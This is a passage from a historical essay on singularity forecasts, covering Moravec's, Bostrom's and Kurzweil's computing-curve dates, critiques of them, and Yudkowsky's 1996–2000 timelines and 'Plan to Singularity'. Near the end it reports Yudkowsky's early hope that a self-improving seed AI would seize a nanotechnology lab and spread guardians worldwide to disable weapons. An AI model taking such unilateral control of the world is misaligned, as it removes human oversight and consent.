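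He relied on that plan in his 2000 article, where he said that supercomputers would reach the upper estimate before 2019 even if their speed doubled only every two years. That date requires counting from Blue Gene, which IBM had not yet built. Counting from the fastest machine in 2000, the same rate gives about 2027. In October 2005 the fastest computer was Blue Gene/L, at 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about a quarter of the planned speed. Doubling every two years from there gives 2023.

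The same machine had passed Moravec's estimate for the human brain, well within the period of 2004 to 2008 that Bostrom had forecast. Bostrom noted this in his third postscript and added that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred in recent years. The lack of a breakthrough did not refute his paper, which had allowed until 2012 for the neuroscience and up to ten years for AI researchers to get access to such computers. But it showed that a correct hardware forecast could leave the date of human-level AI as uncertain as before.

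In March 2008, Bostrom put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%, without giving a new calculation. He saw somewhat more interest in general AI but still no major breakthrough. He still thought people should take the possibility of an earlier arrival seriously.

### Three quantities, one graph

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole method, including his own teenage use of it. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is a dialogue in which he argues with several characters, including an imaginary Moravec who predicts human-level AI for about 2010. In his view, the arrival of AI depends on three quantities:

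- the computing power available, which forecasters can measure and plot over time
- how much researchers know about intelligence and algorithms, which is much harder to measure
- how much computing power it takes to build an AI at each level of knowledge, about which we know almost nothing

As knowledge grows, the hardware needed for AI falls, while the hardware available rises. The two trends will cross at some point, but a forecaster who knows only one of them cannot say when. Yudkowsky compared Moravec to someone who searches for lost keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. The brain is evidence only of how much computing evolution needed, and evolution's methods are very unlike those of engineers. He pointed out that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict AI for the year in which computers can draw 20 watts.

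The imaginary Moravec replies that a thousandfold error moves the date by only ten years, which is the argument that had made the dates feel robust. Yudkowsky answers that Moravec is arguing about the wrong facts. This answer is too quick, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of any finite error about hardware, including an error about how much hardware a given level of knowledge requires. If researchers in 2010 had needed a thousand times the brain's computing power to make up for their ignorance, the delay would still have been ten to fifteen years. Moravec's reply fails only if they knew so little that no realistic amount of hardware would have been enough.

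Bostrom had already raised a smaller version of this problem in his paper. His lower estimate applied only if researchers knew how to replace a group of a thousand neurons with a simpler program. He admitted that they might not learn how until after they had built a human-level AI, too late for it to help. Because of this uncertainty, he gave a thousandfold range, whereas Yudkowsky thought nobody could know how wide the range should be.

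Several commenters objected that Yudkowsky had misread Moravec. The writer Gwern pointed out that Moravec had forecast cheap hardware for the 2020s and treated it as a precondition for the research. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called the portrayal uncharitable. He quoted the 1988 sentence about supercomputers before 2010 and personal computers by 2030, and took Moravec to expect transformative AI between those years, with wide error bars. Daniel Kokotajlo noted that *Mind Children* predicted human-equivalent computing power on a personal computer in forty years, and machines surpassing people in every important way within fifty. Yudkowsky answered that between 1988 and 1998 Moravec might have moved his prediction to a later date. Moravec's 1991 article counts against this, since it already puts reasoning robots in the 2030s. The commenters were right about the date, but the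 objection about the three quantities applies to 2030 as much as to 2010.

Carl Shulman defended the use of hardware trends on other grounds. He thought forecasters should give computing power the most attention because it had grown by many orders of magnitude, while human labour in AI had grown by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy replied that a constant number of researchers still produces better algorithms every year. She doubted that older methods could match recent ones with any reasonable amount of computing power.

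Christiano had some evidence from chess, where people can run old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones. With a modern program, a team could have won the 1995 computer championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by much more than a thousandfold, so by this measure hardware had contributed far more than software. But software had contributed far more to reaching the level of the programs of 2015, because the old programs could not play that well with any amount of computing power.

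## Ray Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

Moravec and Bostrom extended the curve of computing power until a machine matched one human brain. Kurzweil extended it until $1,000 would buy as much computing power as all living human brains combined. His 2029 date is for an observable event, when he expects a computer to have passed the Turing test by conversing so well that judges cannot tell it from a person. His 2045 date depends on his judgement of how much machine computation would count as a transformation of human life.

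### Why Kurzweil trusted the curve

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide, but he expected computing power to keep growing. He had plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 well-known machines from across the twentieth century. Chips were the fifth technology to sustain the growth, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. Whenever one technology approached its limits, engineers had moved to another, and he expected them to move next to three-dimensional circuits.

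The growth was also speeding up. By Kurzweil's figures, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He attributed this to feedback, in which engineers use existing computers to design better ones and people spend more on computing as it becomes more useful. His model combines the two effects into a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate grows exponentially.

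This made his dates look even less sensitive to errors about the brain than Moravec's. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) calculated that underestimating the brain by a factor of a thousand would delay the singularity by only about eight years, and a factor of a billion by about 21 years. With steady doubling every year, the delays would be ten and thirty years. But his later dates require the growth to keep speeding up, whereas Moravec's and Bostrom's required only that it continue.

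### How he arrived at 2029

Kurzweil first predicted human-level AI by 2029 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and he has since bet money on it. In the 2001 essay he estimated the hardware needed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. This gives 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, which he expected $1,000 to buy in about 2023.

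In his 2005 book, Kurzweil checked this estimate against parts of the nervous system. Moravec's work on the retina gave 10¹⁴ operations per second for the whole brain. The neuroscientist Lloyd Watts estimated that a program needs 10¹¹ operations per second to locate sounds as well as people do. The regions responsible contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so scaling up gives about 10¹⁴ again. Researchers at the University of Texas had simulated 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum using 10⁸ operations per second, which implies 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. To be cautious, he settled on 10¹⁶.

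Kurzweil thought the agreement between these figures supported the method. But they all depend on the assumption that a program can reproduce what a region does without imitating each cell. He estimated that simulating every neuron in detail would take about 10¹⁹ calculations per second. None of the figures came from regions that handle language or planning, so Sandberg's doubt about generalising from the retina applies to the other regions too.

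Kurzweil's main curve reached 10¹⁶ operations per second for $1,000 in 2025. He moved this to an earlier date, about 2020, because designers could build specialised chips for calculations that the brain repeats many times, and because at least 99% of the capacity of computers on the Internet was idle. He then added about a decade for the software, which brought him to the end of the 2020s.

That decade depends on neuroscience. Kurzweil had conceded in 2001 that enough hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", and he proposed to develop the software by learning how the brain works and copying its methods. He argued that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, that databases of scans and models were doubling about as fast, and that working models of brain regions followed soon after the data. In the 2020s he expected billions of nanobots, robots no larger than blood cells,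 to travel through the brain's capillaries and record its activity. He cited the human genome as a precedent. Critics had calculated that reading it would take thousands of years at the speeds first available, but researchers finished slightly ahead of their fifteen-year schedule.

The research group AI Impacts went through the book's argument step by step in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). It objected that Kurzweil calls progress towards the software fast without measuring it in years or comparing it with progress in hardware, so it remains unclear whether the software would be ready in time. Progress in sequencing the genome does not settle this. Geneticists could count how much of the genome was left to read because they knew what a finished sequence would consist of, but there was no such count of what was left to understand about the brain, and sharper brain images do not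 necessarily bring a better explanation.

### The calculation behind 2045

The second date comes from comparing machines with all of humanity. Kurzweil assumed ten billion people at 10¹⁶ operations per second each, which makes 10²⁶ for the human race. He expected the world to spend $10¹² a year on computing by 2030, up from more than $10¹¹ in 2005, and $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ operations per second in the early 2030s. The computers sold in one year would then have a capacity of

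(10¹² ÷ 10³) × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ operations per second,

which is equal to that of all human brains. Kurzweil wrote that this "will not represent the Singularity", because it would not yet be a profound expansion of intelligence. By the mid-2040s he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ operations per second by itself. One year's computers would then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and for that reason he set the date at 2045.

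The curves for machines and people cross in the early 2030s, not in 2045. For the later date, Kurzweil chose a point a billion times beyond the crossing, and he did not explain why he used a billion instead of a thousand or a million. AI Impacts could find no reason why the events of the mid-2040s would cause a profound disruption if those of the early 2030s did not. It thought the billionfold figure might make some sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened.

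The effect of this choice can be worked out from the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), where Kurzweil fitted a formula to his data on twentieth-century computers. If *S* is the number of operations per second that $1,000 buys, then

*S* = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

The table applies the formula to several possible thresholds, with spending at $10¹² a year throughout.

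| One year's computers, compared with all human brains | Operations per second needed for $1,000 | Year by the appendix formula | Year in the main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10¹⁷ | 2026 | Early 2030s |
| A thousand times | 10²⁰ | 2034 | – |
| A million times | 10²³ | 2042 | – |
| A billion times | 10²⁶ | 2049 | 2045 |
| A trillion times | 10²⁹ | 2055 | – |

Kurzweil could therefore have defended any year from the 2020s to the 2050s with the same data and the same formula.

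The table also shows that the main text and the appendix are inconsistent. To get from 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s to 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s, computing power would have to double thirty times in about thirteen years, or about once every five months. The formula spreads the same growth over 23 years. Kurzweil allowed that specialised chips and idle computers might raise the figure for the early 2030s to 10²⁰, which would leave twenty doublings at about eight months each. If computing power kept doubling every year from 10¹⁷ in 2032, it would reach 10²⁶ in 2062. In the same chapter, he wrote that $1,000 of computing would exceed all human brains by 2050, which fits the appendix better than it fits 2045.

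AI Impacts raised two smaller objections. First, Kurzweil counted only the computers made in a single year, although he wanted a comparison with all the computers in use. Including the older machines moves the date by only about a year, because when output doubles every year, the output of all earlier years adds up to no more than that of the latest year. Second, Kurzweil argued that machine intelligence would be more powerful than human intelligence of equal capacity, because machines share skills, remember accurately and always work at full capacity. AI Impacts noted that having some advantages does not show that a machine is better overall. The calculation estimates how much computing there will be, and it gives a date for a transformation of intelligence only if the 2029 prediction about software has already come true.

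### Why the curve should stay steady once machines do the research

The sixteen years between the two dates are hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's account of what follows human-level AI. In 2001 he wrote that a computer that reached human intelligence would "necessarily soar past it". He imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and working a thousand times faster, so that one year would be like a millennium. Some of them would presumably design computers and make the price of computing fall faster. Yet in his forecasts for the 2030s and 2040s, the price keeps falling along the curve that human engineers had established.

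In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recalled a 2001 exchange with Kurzweil, whose graph showed a $1,000 computer matching one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion, all on the same trend. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to extend the trend past the point where there were minds with a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Kurzweil replied that those minds would be what kept Moore's law going.

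Yudkowsky thought this reversed cause and effect. Chips improve because engineers solve problems, so faster engineers should improve them faster. Suppose that human engineers double the speed of computers in 18 months, and that the engineers themselves then run on computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and the speed becomes infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky did not believe this would literally happen, because physical limits would stop the growth and even very fast thinkers have to wait for experiments and equipment. But he expected the trend to bend sharply upwards. It would stay on Kurzweil's curve only if chips became harder to design at exactly the rate at which the designers became more capable, and he saw no reason to expect that.

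Yudkowsky also gave the best reply he could think of, which was that people have measured the progress of chips for decades but nobody has measured the "difficulty" of designing them, so the measured trend deserves more trust. A commenter named Tim Tyler had argued instead that chip engineers already use computers, so the trend already includes the feedback. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky answered by asking readers to imagine Intel's engineers restricted to the computers of 1998 and consider how much that would delay the next generation of chips. Better tools help engineers with part of their work but do not make the engineers think faster.

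Kurzweil did consider runaway growth, and showed in the appendix that if knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its square, it becomes infinite at a definite date. He rejected this because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a universe with finite matter and energy, and because the data fitted a double exponential. The first reason shows only that growth must stop somewhere, possibly far above his curve. As for the second, the data are weak evidence about research done by machines because they come from a century in which people did all the research.

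Yudkowsky cautioned that Kurzweil was answering on the spot and might since have changed his position. The objection still applies to the published dates. If human-level AI arrives in 2029 and speeds up chip design, the computing power Kurzweil expected in 2045 should arrive well before then, unless factories and experiments delay it. Someone who accepts the 2029 date therefore has a reason to think 2045 is too late.

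None of this gives a better date for AI itself. In *The Singularity Is Far*, a review of Kurzweil's book, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson guessed that human-level AI was still "many more centuries or millennia" away, partly because researchers could not yet answer much easier questions that came first. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Moore's law was useless for predicting when AI would arrive, but that not knowing how to build something is no evidence that it is far off. He wrote that heavier-than-air flight still looked fifty years away or impossible five years before people achieved it.

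### What Kurzweil concluded about risk

Kurzweil argued that because technology was accelerating, its dangers were closer than most experts believed. In the 2001 essay, he described a Nobel laureate who had dismissed self-replicating nanomachines as a hundred years away. Kurzweil had replied that this was a fair estimate at the current rate of progress, but that the rate was doubling every decade, so a century's worth of progress would take only 25 years. He defended Joy on this point but rejected Joy's proposal to give up the research.

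In 2005 Kurzweil devoted a chapter to the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which for him included AI. He distinguished broad relinquishment, abandoning whole fields, from "fine-grained" relinquishment, forgoing particular dangerous lines of work. He associated the broad kind with totalitarian government and favoured the fine-grained kind. Under it, other research would continue, and people would put more effort into technologies that protect against the dangerous ones.

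Kurzweil was hopeful about superhuman machines because he expected them to be copies and extensions of human minds. Engineers would base them on the brain, people would merge with them, and civilization would remain human. In 2001 he wrote that people who chose not to enhance themselves would see the new intelligences as "transcendent servants" that spent a trivial part of their power on satisfying human wishes. He described a good outcome but gave little argument that it would happen. A mind modelled on a human one could inherit human aggression, as Vinge had warned about enhanced people, and an AI built in some other way might not resemble a human mind.

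Kurzweil's dates also give no one a reason to hurry. He regarded even the Great Depression as a weak cycle on top of the trend, after which the economy returned to where it would have been without it. If progress is that robust, a small group of researchers can hardly bring the singularity forward, and they will not miss it by working slowly. They can still try to live long enough to see it, and according to Aaronson, Kurzweil was taking hundreds of dietary supplements a day to improve his chances.

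### The Singularity Summits

Some of Kurzweil's earlier forecasts were circulating among people concerned about AI risk before he published the 2045 date. In February 2001, J. R. Molloy, a subscriber to the extropian list, pasted a version of the 2001 essay into a message so it would not be lost. The Singularity Summits later brought Kurzweil's predictions to much larger audiences. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the Singularity Institute founded the annual conference in 2006 with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, and it regularly drew more than 800 people.

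Stanford University hosted the first Summit in May 2006, with Kurzweil as keynote speaker. In *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded the press release to the extropian list. Kurzweil predicted in the release that computers would pass the Turing test by 2029 and that by the 2040s civilization would be "billions of times more intelligent". The Singularity Institute was publicising dates based on a curve that its own research fellow had questioned five years earlier. Bostrom was also scheduled to discuss whether superintelligence would reduce the risk of human extinction, and Yudkowsky to discuss how people could shape an intelligence explosion for humanity's benefit.

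*Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007), an article in *Reason* magazine, reported that about 600 people attended the 2007 event. Speaking by video, Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 laptop would be able to simulate a brain within fifteen years and that AI would exist before 2030. Yudkowsky used his talk to separate three ideas called the singularity: Vinge's future that human minds cannot foresee, Kurzweil's accelerating technological change, and Good's intelligence explosion. He said that the three supported one another but that none required the others. A listener could therefore worry about an intelligence explosion without accepting Kurzweil's date of 2045.

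Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, questioned whether progress was accelerating. He said world economic output had grown at a fairly steady 1.6% a year for a century, and life expectancy showed no acceleration. Kurzweil replied that his claim was mainly about information technology, and that output figures don't capture improvements in quality. A new iMac cost $1,149, while a far weaker Apple II had cost $2,275 in 1977. His reply supports the hardware curve, but in making it he also concedes that the curve does not describe technology in general.

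Kurzweil took part in every Summit from 2006 to 2012. Forbes (2009) reported that he took the stage to wild applause in 2009. A correspondent for The New Atlantis (2009) compared him to a king who comes down after the play to give his judgement, and noticed that much of the talk came straight from his book. At the 2011 Summit, Dmitry Itskov presented a Russian project called "Immortality 2045".

The Summits and the 2045 date can't explain why the Singularity Institute was in a hurry in its first years, because Yudkowsky's Plan came out five years before Kurzweil published 2045. Kurzweil's 2029 date was already in print when Yudkowsky wrote the Plan, but expecting AI in 2029 is no reason to try to finish it by 2010 or 2005. A dispute in April 2006, in the comments on Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, also supports this. A reader, Kip Werking, quoted the institute's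 commitment on its website "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity". Tyler Emerson, the institute's director, answered that some of the site was four or five years out of date, so that material also predates Kurzweil's book. Another passage Werking quoted called the singularity "something that we can actually go out and do" and contrasted this with the idea that it inevitably happens to humanity. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is much closer to the second view.

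### The dates in 2024

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil stood by both dates and wrote that the world had "kept on schedule". As evidence, he reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as when the previous book came out. That is about 13 doublings in 18 years, or one every 16 months. In 2005 he had said that the doubling time was already one year and would keep shrinking.

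He also changed how he defined the singularity, including what he measured and how much of it he required, but kept the date of 2045. In 2005 he chose that year because he expected the computers built in it to have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. In 2024 he defined the singularity as people merging with AI and gaining millions of times the computing power that biology gave them.

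## Eliezer Yudkowsky's Plan to Singularity and the race with nanotechnology

Between 1996 and 2001, Yudkowsky brought his date for the singularity forward by more than fifteen years. His idea of the singularity stayed more or less the same, the creation of an intelligence greater than ours, whereas Kurzweil had changed what the year 2045 stood for without changing the year. Yudkowsky had started from the computing curve, like everyone else, but by the time he published *The Plan to Singularity* in January 2000, his timetable depended on nanotechnology.

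### The calculation of 1996

Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, copied onto her blog the opening of "Staring into the Singularity", an essay Yudkowsky wrote as a teenager. He noted that computing speed doubles every two years, and asked what happens when AIs do the research. His answer was the argument he later used against Kurzweil's smooth curve, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Starting from two years instead of 18 months, the whole infinite series adds up to

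2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

The four years begin when computers match the brain. Yudkowsky wrote that current computing speeds, the doubling time and an estimate for the brain put the match in 2021, but he did not give those figures there. *Nanotechnology*, a message sent to the extropian list in November 1996, contains a version of the argument with figures: the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second, current computers perform 10¹², computers double in power every 18 months, and the singularity comes in about 2025. A factor of 10⁵ is 16.6 doublings, which take 25 years and put hardware parity in 2021. The later doublings take three years in total, which puts the singularity in late 2024. So 2021 looks like Yudkowsky's year for parity, with the singularity three or four years later.

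Both versions assume that machines will start doing research as soon as the hardware is fast enough. Papworth was reminded of an old joke in which the number of Elvis impersonators grows so fast that they make up a third of the world's population by 2019.

Yudkowsky ended the passage by saying that he would like to do it sooner. This was only a wish at that stage, and the essay's forecast did not depend on it.

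### From 2025 to 2008

Jim Fehlinger, the extropian subscriber who joked about his mortgage in January 2001, remembered Yudkowsky's singularity date moving from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. He asked whether the latest date depended on a software breakthrough or a new kind of hardware. Yudkowsky gave four reasons for the change.

The main one was that he thought he knew how to build the machine. He had imagined the whole human race would network its computers to run a seed AI, his term for an AI that starts below human level and improves its own design until it surpasses people. He now believed he could build one himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers.

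In an earlier piece, *The next 100 months*, Yudkowsky (1999) described how he hoped events would go. On 8 January 2008, people around the world would donate a day's spare computing power to the Singularity Institute, which did not exist when he wrote. By 9 a.m. Eastern time the seed AI would be rewriting itself, and by 10 it would control a small nanotechnology laboratory in the institute's basement. By 2 p.m. the singularity would have reached the whole planet, leaving "no time to panic". This was a hope rather than a forecast, and seven weeks before writing it he had given 2020 as his estimate for the field without him.

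His second reason was that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can take very few steps in sequence and has to make up for this by doing an enormous number at once. Yudkowsky compared it to running a spreadsheet on a 200-hertz processor, which would also take a huge amount of parallel hardware. A modern chip can take the steps in sequence. He therefore cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by three or four orders of magnitude.

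With doublings every 18 months, a cut of that size brings the date forward by fifteen to twenty years, from 2025 to between 2005 and 2010. That alone could account for the 2008 date. Moravec and Bostrom had treated a thousandfold error about the brain as nearly harmless because it moves the date so little, but fifteen years matter a great deal to someone deciding what to do with his twenties. The argument gives a reason to think that fast chips need fewer operations than the brain, but Yudkowsky offered no measurement to support a reduction of three or four orders of magnitude.

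He also said that nanotechnology had moved much faster than he expected, and cognitive science and commercial AI somewhat faster. His last reason was that he used to ask how absurd it was to expect a Social Security pension before the singularity, and now asked when he needed to act to be in time. The new question called for the earliest plausible date instead of the latest. His range still ran to 2020, so part of the shift from 2025 to 2008 came from choosing a different point to quote.

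Even so, he was very sure of the new range. He told Fehlinger that 2025 now seemed so ridiculously late that he could "go ahead and rely on it".

### Why nanotechnology meant war

In January 1999 Yudkowsky, then nineteen, argued on the extropian list that nuclear deterrence would not work with nanotechnology. He thought nanotechnological weapons would be more destructive than nuclear ones. A country could develop them with less warning to its rivals, and would have more to gain from using them and a better chance of winning with a first strike. A nuclear power that saw a rival getting ahead might attack while it still could. He also feared that researchers would naively publish what they knew and that someone would use it to reduce the Earth to "grey goo", a mass of self-replicating machines. He thought the defences nanotechnologists had proposed might stop malfunctioning machines, but not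 military ones.

The only halfway sane analysis Yudkowsky had seen was Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper from the University of Maryland. Gubrud thought that American military planners, who were preparing for 2005 to 2025, had overlooked how molecular manufacturing would change warfare. Nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate between the great powers, but Gubrud did not expect self-replicating factories to do the same.

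Another subscriber, Billy Brown, objected that even a full nuclear war, though it would kill a huge number of people, would only set industry back to its pre-Second World War level for a couple of decades, and the singularity would still come. Yudkowsky replied that what mattered was whether the survivors would have better odds the second time. He guessed not, because the means of building nanotechnology would recover faster than the Internet, and public fear of technology would slow efforts to improve intelligence more than weapons development.

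Yudkowsky concluded that humanity's main hope was "a quick kill via AI", and that the best way to get it was an open-source effort on the scale of Linux, the free operating system that volunteers had helped to write. Although he was young, he would not ask for more time to prepare, "because Zyvex won't wait". Zyvex was a company working on molecular nanotechnology.

Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, quotes an essay on when nanotechnology would arrive, which Yudkowsky last revised when he was about twenty. Yudkowsky recalled a graph of the smallest piece of matter that people could manipulate, which reached the size of an atom in about 2035. He set it aside because IBM scientists had already spelled out the company's name in single xenon atoms, and others had recently made chemical bonds by pushing atoms together. Drexler's rough estimate was 2013, and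 Yudkowsky's own was "no later than 2010".

Yudkowsky rejected a trend-derived date for nanotechnology in favor of one 25 years earlier. He reasoned that people could already move atoms, which was true, but moving a few atoms with a microscope is very different from building a machine that copies itself. To show how close he thought nanotechnology was, he imagined in the same essay a time machine delivering 100 kilobytes of data from the future, enough to specify a protein that would give us nanotechnology overnight. But much was still missing, because nobody knew how to work out those 100 kilobytes.

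### CRNS time and the deadline

In June 1999 Yudkowsky told the list that he was working on a path from the existing software industry to a superhuman AI. He remarked that a futurist sees possibilities and a singularitarian sees goals. In the resulting "Plan to Singularity", he said he was "not projecting the course of the future, but describing how to change it", and he worked backwards from the seed AI to determine the sequence of technologies.

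To decide what to work on, he gave each important technology a CRNS date, as he had done for AI in 1999. He left the effects of rival technologies out of these dates, so his date for AI did not account for the very fast computers that nanotechnology would make possible. In the table, "uploading" means copying a human mind into a computer.

| Technology | CRNS date | Years after nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
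| Nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier (even odds) | – |
| Adults with brains modified for greater rationality | 2015 | 5 |
| AI | 2020 | 10 |
| Headbands linking brain and computer | 2020 | 10 |
| People with brains modified in childhood start contributing | 2030 | 20 |
| Uploading | 2040 | 30 |
| Widespread uploading | 2060 | 50 |

Yudkowsky used these figures to work out which technologies could still beat nanotechnology, and how much faster they would have to develop. He thought uploading had basically no chance, because it was thirty years behind and hard to speed up. AI was ten years behind, but as software it was cheap to invest in and comparatively easy to accelerate. From the table alone, modified adults looked closer than AI, but he preferred AI because he thought he could speed it up.

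Yudkowsky called these dates best guesses, and none of them came from Moore's law. In 1999 he had said that AI researchers would need until 2020 "to think their way out of a cardboard box" without him. For nanotechnology, he started from Drexler's prediction of 2015 in a 1995 magazine article and adjusted it for later news. He first gave a 95% chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020, a 65% chance between 2007 and 2015, and even odds by 2012. New breakthroughs and large investments then persuaded him to move the midpoint to 2010 or earlier.

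On those odds, a project that finished on time in 2010 would still have about an even chance of losing the race to nanotechnology. The chance of nanotechnology before 2005 was roughly one in six, assuming that the rest of the curve moved two years along with its midpoint and that the chances outside the middle range were equal on both sides. That is a good reason to prefer 2005 as a target, even for someone who thought it unlikely to be met.

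Yudkowsky was unsure that time was so short. He wrote that AI and nanotechnology might equally well both develop more slowly, and that the project could not count on finishing by 2005 or on having until 2020 to finish. Elsewhere in the Plan he was more pessimistic and thought the deadline itself might be closer to 2005.

### What haste meant in practice

Yudkowsky thought a private team would be too slow. He wanted AI to develop on what people then called "Internet time", the speed at which the World Wide Web had grown. A small group of singularitarians would write the core programs and give them away, volunteers would improve them, and companies would build products on top of them. To make this profitable, the first AIs would do the unglamorous work of helping programmers find bugs and maintain software. Businesses spent enormous sums on software, so he expected them to adopt anything that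 cut the cost. Debugging and maintaining software would also be practice for an AI that had to rewrite its own code.

The work would begin with Flare, a new programming language. Flare was not strictly necessary for AI, but it was easier to write and to explain, and early success would attract people and money. Yudkowsky would meanwhile design the first version of the AI. He described all his development times as wild guesses:

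- six months to a year for the first public version of Flare, and one to two years for one stable enough to use for AI
- two to three years until the AI did something impressive enough to attract volunteers
- another year before businesses could use it, so that a substantial number of users would take at least four years
- six more years for everything else

The last six years were to include programs that understood and optimised their own code, two major redesigns of the AI, and finally the seed AI, which Yudkowsky called the hardest research project humanity would ever face. He saw no point in scheduling any of this so far ahead. Six years was what the ten-year deadline left after the first four, so the deadline determined the length of the hardest part. He admitted that these figures made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic".

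The budget fitted the deadline even less well. Legal work for an institute with no income would cost between $1,000 and $12,000. About $100,000 would be enough to start, with one full-time programmer on Flare and Yudkowsky on the AI, and $300,000 would fund them for at least three years. With around $10 million, the institute could employ whole teams and get as far as it needed to, given indefinite time. Yudkowsky thought it might beat nanotechnology only if it had $100 million to $1 billion. By his own figures, the project needed at least a thousand times its starting budget to finish on time. He hoped that the new industry would do much of the work for free, and that the singularity would become the favourite charity of Silicon Valley's millionaires.

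He applied the deadline to quite small decisions. He ruled out venture capital because building a company and selling its shares would take too long, and by then "the planet will probably have fried". An American patent lasts twenty years, so a new patent on a method the AI needed would expire only after the deadline. He proposed a licence requiring anyone who built on the institute's software to let the open-source project use their inventions. He did not assume the computing trend would continue. Chip factories were becoming more expensive with every generation, and customers were starting to wonder whether they needed the newest machine, so he wanted the AI industry to give them a reason to keep buying. He also meant to avoid regulation and expected little from academic AI.

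Yudkowsky did not want people to work sixteen-hour days. He thought a sound plan assumes that people work at about half their capacity and keeps the rest for emergencies. He wanted full-time staff on proper salaries because sacrifice would wear them out.

Yudkowsky soon set aside the part of the Plan meant to provide speed. In a note added after the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, he wrote that much of the document was obsolete. He said an AI industry might be unnecessary, the institute did not intend to work in the open, and a private team would build the seed AI in three stages. He now thought building it might take fewer resources than he had believed, and he kept the older strategy as a fallback. Work on Flare went ahead for a time. Garfinkel quotes a promise in documentation from 2001 that Flare would solve problems no other language realistically could, and considers this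 substantially overconfident.

### If nanotechnology came first

Yudkowsky also planned for the possibility that nanotechnology would arrive first. His first concern was that some part of humanity survive, probably in space stations that could support life indefinitely and were out of the line of fire. Engineers would design the stations in advance to minimize the time between the invention of nanotechnology and the first launch. He thought even a paper on what such a station would need was worth funding.

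Yudkowsky thought the most effective fallback was to design a seed AI in advance for computers that did not exist yet. Nanotechnology would make computers far more powerful, and an AI that was too stupid to improve itself on ordinary machines might manage it by searching through vastly more possibilities. IBM's Deep Blue had relied on a similar kind of search to beat Kasparov at chess. If the design was ready, the singularity would come soon after the first nanocomputers.

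The deadline is less strict because the project would be too late only once someone used nanotechnological weapons, and the invention of nanotechnology would itself bring AI closer. The outcome then depends on whether nanotechnology produces computers or weapons first. Yudkowsky expected the computers to arrive early and possibly be sold commercially, but he admitted that he could not find a good account of the stages nanotechnology would go through or how long each would last.

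Yudkowsky's more desperate ideas included having doctors attach tiny devices to a volunteer's neurons to make that person intelligent enough to finish the AI. He noted, however, that machines able to work inside a body would probably come later than weapons that worked in the open air. He also suggested storing AI research in Australia in case of a nuclear war, along with a time capsule built to last a thousand years.

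Under the Plan, the finished AI would need nanotechnology, so the race was over who would have it first, and Yudkowsky wanted that to be the AI. He thought a superintelligence with a microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins could probably develop nanotechnology in a couple of days. The AI would then fill the world with tiny guardians to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots.

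### Two actions and three futures

Yudkowsky called the skill of choosing between futures "navigation". It uses the standard rule of choosing the action with the highest expected value. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of the possible futures, each multiplied by its estimated probability given that action.

He gave an example with two actions but did not work it through. The first has a 30% chance of leading to nanowar, a war fought with nanotechnological weapons, and a 50% chance of leading to the singularity. The second lowers the chance of nanowar to 20% but also lowers the chance of the singularity to 45%. That leaves a 20% chance of neither after the first action and a 35% chance after the second.

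Suppose the singularity is worth 1, nanowar is worth −*L*, and an outcome with neither is worth 0. The first action is then worth 0.50 − 0.30*L* and the second 0.45 − 0.20*L*, so the second is better when *L* is greater than 0.5.

| Value of nanowar | First action | Second action | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | First |
| −0.25 | 0.425 | 0.40 | First |
| −0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | Equal |
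| −1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | Second |
| −10 | −2.50 | −1.55 | Second |

Anyone who thinks nanowar is at least half as bad as the singularity is good should accept a five-point drop in the chance of success for a ten-point drop in the chance of nanowar. Since Yudkowsky thought nanowar might kill everyone, the second action looks like the obvious choice for him.

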